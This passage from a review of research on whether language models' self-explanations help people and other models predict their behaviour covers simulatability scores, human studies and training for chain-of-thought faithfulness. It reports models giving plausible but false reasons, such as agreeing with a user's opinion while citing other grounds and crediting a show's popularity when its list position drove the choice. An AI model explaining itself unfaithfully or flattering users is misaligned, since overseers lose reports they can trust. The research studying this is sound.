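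Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations worked slightly better for all five families they compared. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the families, the replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what the readers learned was therefore available from another model's explanation, and was presumably about which facts a sensible model would consider.

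Randomness limits these scores, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who always knew the most likely answer of the model Qwen3-32B would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The gain from the model's explanations was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

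### What happened when people read the explanations

All of those readers were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested people, using GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. The 28 volunteers were university students. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. They predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

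The study also tested whether the type of follow-up matters. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the researchers created the rest by making controlled changes based on pragmatics, the study of how context and unstated assumptions affect meaning.

| Change to the original question | Example of a follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
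| A related term | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car*? (originally "a car") | 76% | 80% |
| A weaker or stronger quantity | Do *some* birds fly? (originally "all") | 82% | 84% |
| A changed assumption | If Dustin Hoffman's Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins, could they replace the pins? | 36% | 40% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
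| New question by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. The margin of error for comparing two sets of 700 independent answers is roughly 5 percentage points, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have helped, since the volunteers were answering for the second time. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale over the same two rounds.

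The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a general criterion they could apply to the follow-up, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. For instance, GPT-4's explanation of why Oscars can't replace bowling pins was about the real statuettes and didn't indicate how GPT-4 would treat modified ones. Some details were persuasive without being informative. For example, one volunteer expected GPT-4 to judge police officers to be in danger because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

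Language models took the same test and appeared to gain far more than people did, though the models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. The table shows the average results for GPT-4.1 as a reader of GPT-4's chain-of-thought reasoning.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which it made a prediction | 64% | 81% |
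| Correct, of those predictions | 84% | 86% |
| Correct, of all questions | 54% | 70% |

Most of the 16-point gain came from GPT-4.1 making more predictions rather than more accurate ones. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to make one, its scores would have been about 72% and 79%, a gain of 7 points. That is still more than people gained, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

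### Reasoning, highlights and fluent prose

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared several forms of explanation to see which best helps a reader predict a language model's answers, with GPT-5-mini as the reader. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's exact answer to the second question.

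Some of the explanations were feature attributions put into words. A fixed template stated that the model mainly relied on the highest-scoring part of the passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
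| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

A stilted template containing a whole sentence from the passage was much more useful than another language model's fluent prose, perhaps because the rewriting lost wording that the reader needed.

The large gain from chain-of-thought reasoning conflicts with the earlier results. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the study with the 28 volunteers found a clear difference between reasoning and post-hoc explanations. The type of question may explain the conflict. When a model reasons about a passage, it often writes down which facts are in the passage and which are missing, and this can also help people predict its answer to the next question. A post-hoc explanation of a single answer needs to include much less.

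If so, the reasoning is also partly a summary of the passage, which is useful whichever model wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for predictions about Llama itself.

### Training a model to explain itself

If explanations can be scored by the predictions they lead to, developers can train models to give explanations that score higher. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this in two settings.

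In the first, they planted a cue in a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A second language model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what that model would have answered without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction, whether or not the cue had changed the answer. When its reasoning didn't lead to a correct prediction, the first model rewrote it to state the cue's influence.

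In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave the plausible reason that the offence was minor, but it gave the opposite answer when the user's opinion was left out. After training, its reasoning included the words "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

In this setting, the training raised a combined score for detecting the cue's influence and avoiding false alarms by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the reader detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

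The improvement in the first setting did not carry over to the second, where the new questions were ordinary variations on the original with no planted cue. Accuracy there rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning. The method also helped little with cues against an answer.

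Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran models on real users' prompts, picked out unexpected responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

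They then trained two models to explain such behaviour and its causes. Five language models, from weak to strong, read the original exchange and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

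An explanation can seem helpful or harmful depending on who reads it. If it points to the right prediction 70% of the time, a reader who would be right 60% of the time without it does better by following it, while one who would be right 85% of the time does worse.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the tasks. A description of a patient contains a few relevant facts, and a model that relies on them for sensible reasons will often be right if it gives those reasons. This would also explain why borrowed explanations worked almost as well. But few people would guess that renaming "max" and "min" could correct an error about a function's range. A plausible explanation is more likely to be wrong when a model behaves oddly, which is also when people most need a faithful one.

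The two papers also disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with borrowed explanations suggests it does. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same evidence and found that a model was no better than an outsider at predicting how edits would change its own behaviour. The question remains open because one test used written explanations and the other used yes/no predictions after training.

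### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Using language models in place of human readers saves money, so it matters how well they represent people. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people on the general-knowledge questions (a kappa of 0.49) nearly as much as people agreed with each other (0.50). GPT-3.5's agreement with people was only 0.34. GPT-4 also matched people on a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, but people agreed so little with each other on that task (0.27) that this was an easy standard to meet.

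Agreement was lower with the 28 volunteers. GPT-3.5 made the same yes/no prediction as they did about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model, averaged about 57%. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 60% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.2. The tasks differed, which may explain the gap. Chen and colleagues' readers had passed a test and judged what an explanation logically implied, and they could answer that it implied nothing. The volunteers had to guess even when they had no idea.

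Stand-ins also need to show correctly whether an explanation helps, which matters more than matching people answer by answer. The evidence that they do this is poor. Language models gained clearly from GPT-4's explanations, while people gained little or nothing that the study could detect. Karvonen and colleagues' results also show that the choice of stand-in can determine whether an explanation appears to help or harm. Nobody has shown whether a loan applicant reads more like the weak readers in that work or the strong ones.

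### People reading a model's reasoning

Many newer models write long reasoning before they answer, and people may take it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *ReTrace* (2025) tested visual displays of such reasoning and asked people to summarise the model's strategy and find the step at which it became confident. These questions test whether a person can follow the text, but not whether they know how the model used it.

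Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this second point. They took the reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one.

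Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. Even on questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. People had to find the earlier sentence in the model's reasoning that led to "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first. An earlier sentence that contained the distance was a natural choice, but removing it had no such effect, perhaps because the distance also appeared in the original problem.

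In this example, the removal changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily how it solved the problem. A person could fail every such question and still predict the model's final answer. The experiment shows only that people can't tell how the parts of the model's reasoning depend on each other just by reading it as they would read another person's.

A model's reasoning can also give a false cause for its answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and wrote in its reasoning that the show "was a big hit". The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. A reader of the original reasoning would have expected the show's position to make no difference.

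The layout of a model's reasoning also affects how well people check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, including a bare answer, a simple sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Some solutions contained one planted error. The task measured whether people could find mistakes in the text, not whether they could predict the model. People preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but found errors better with simple steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.
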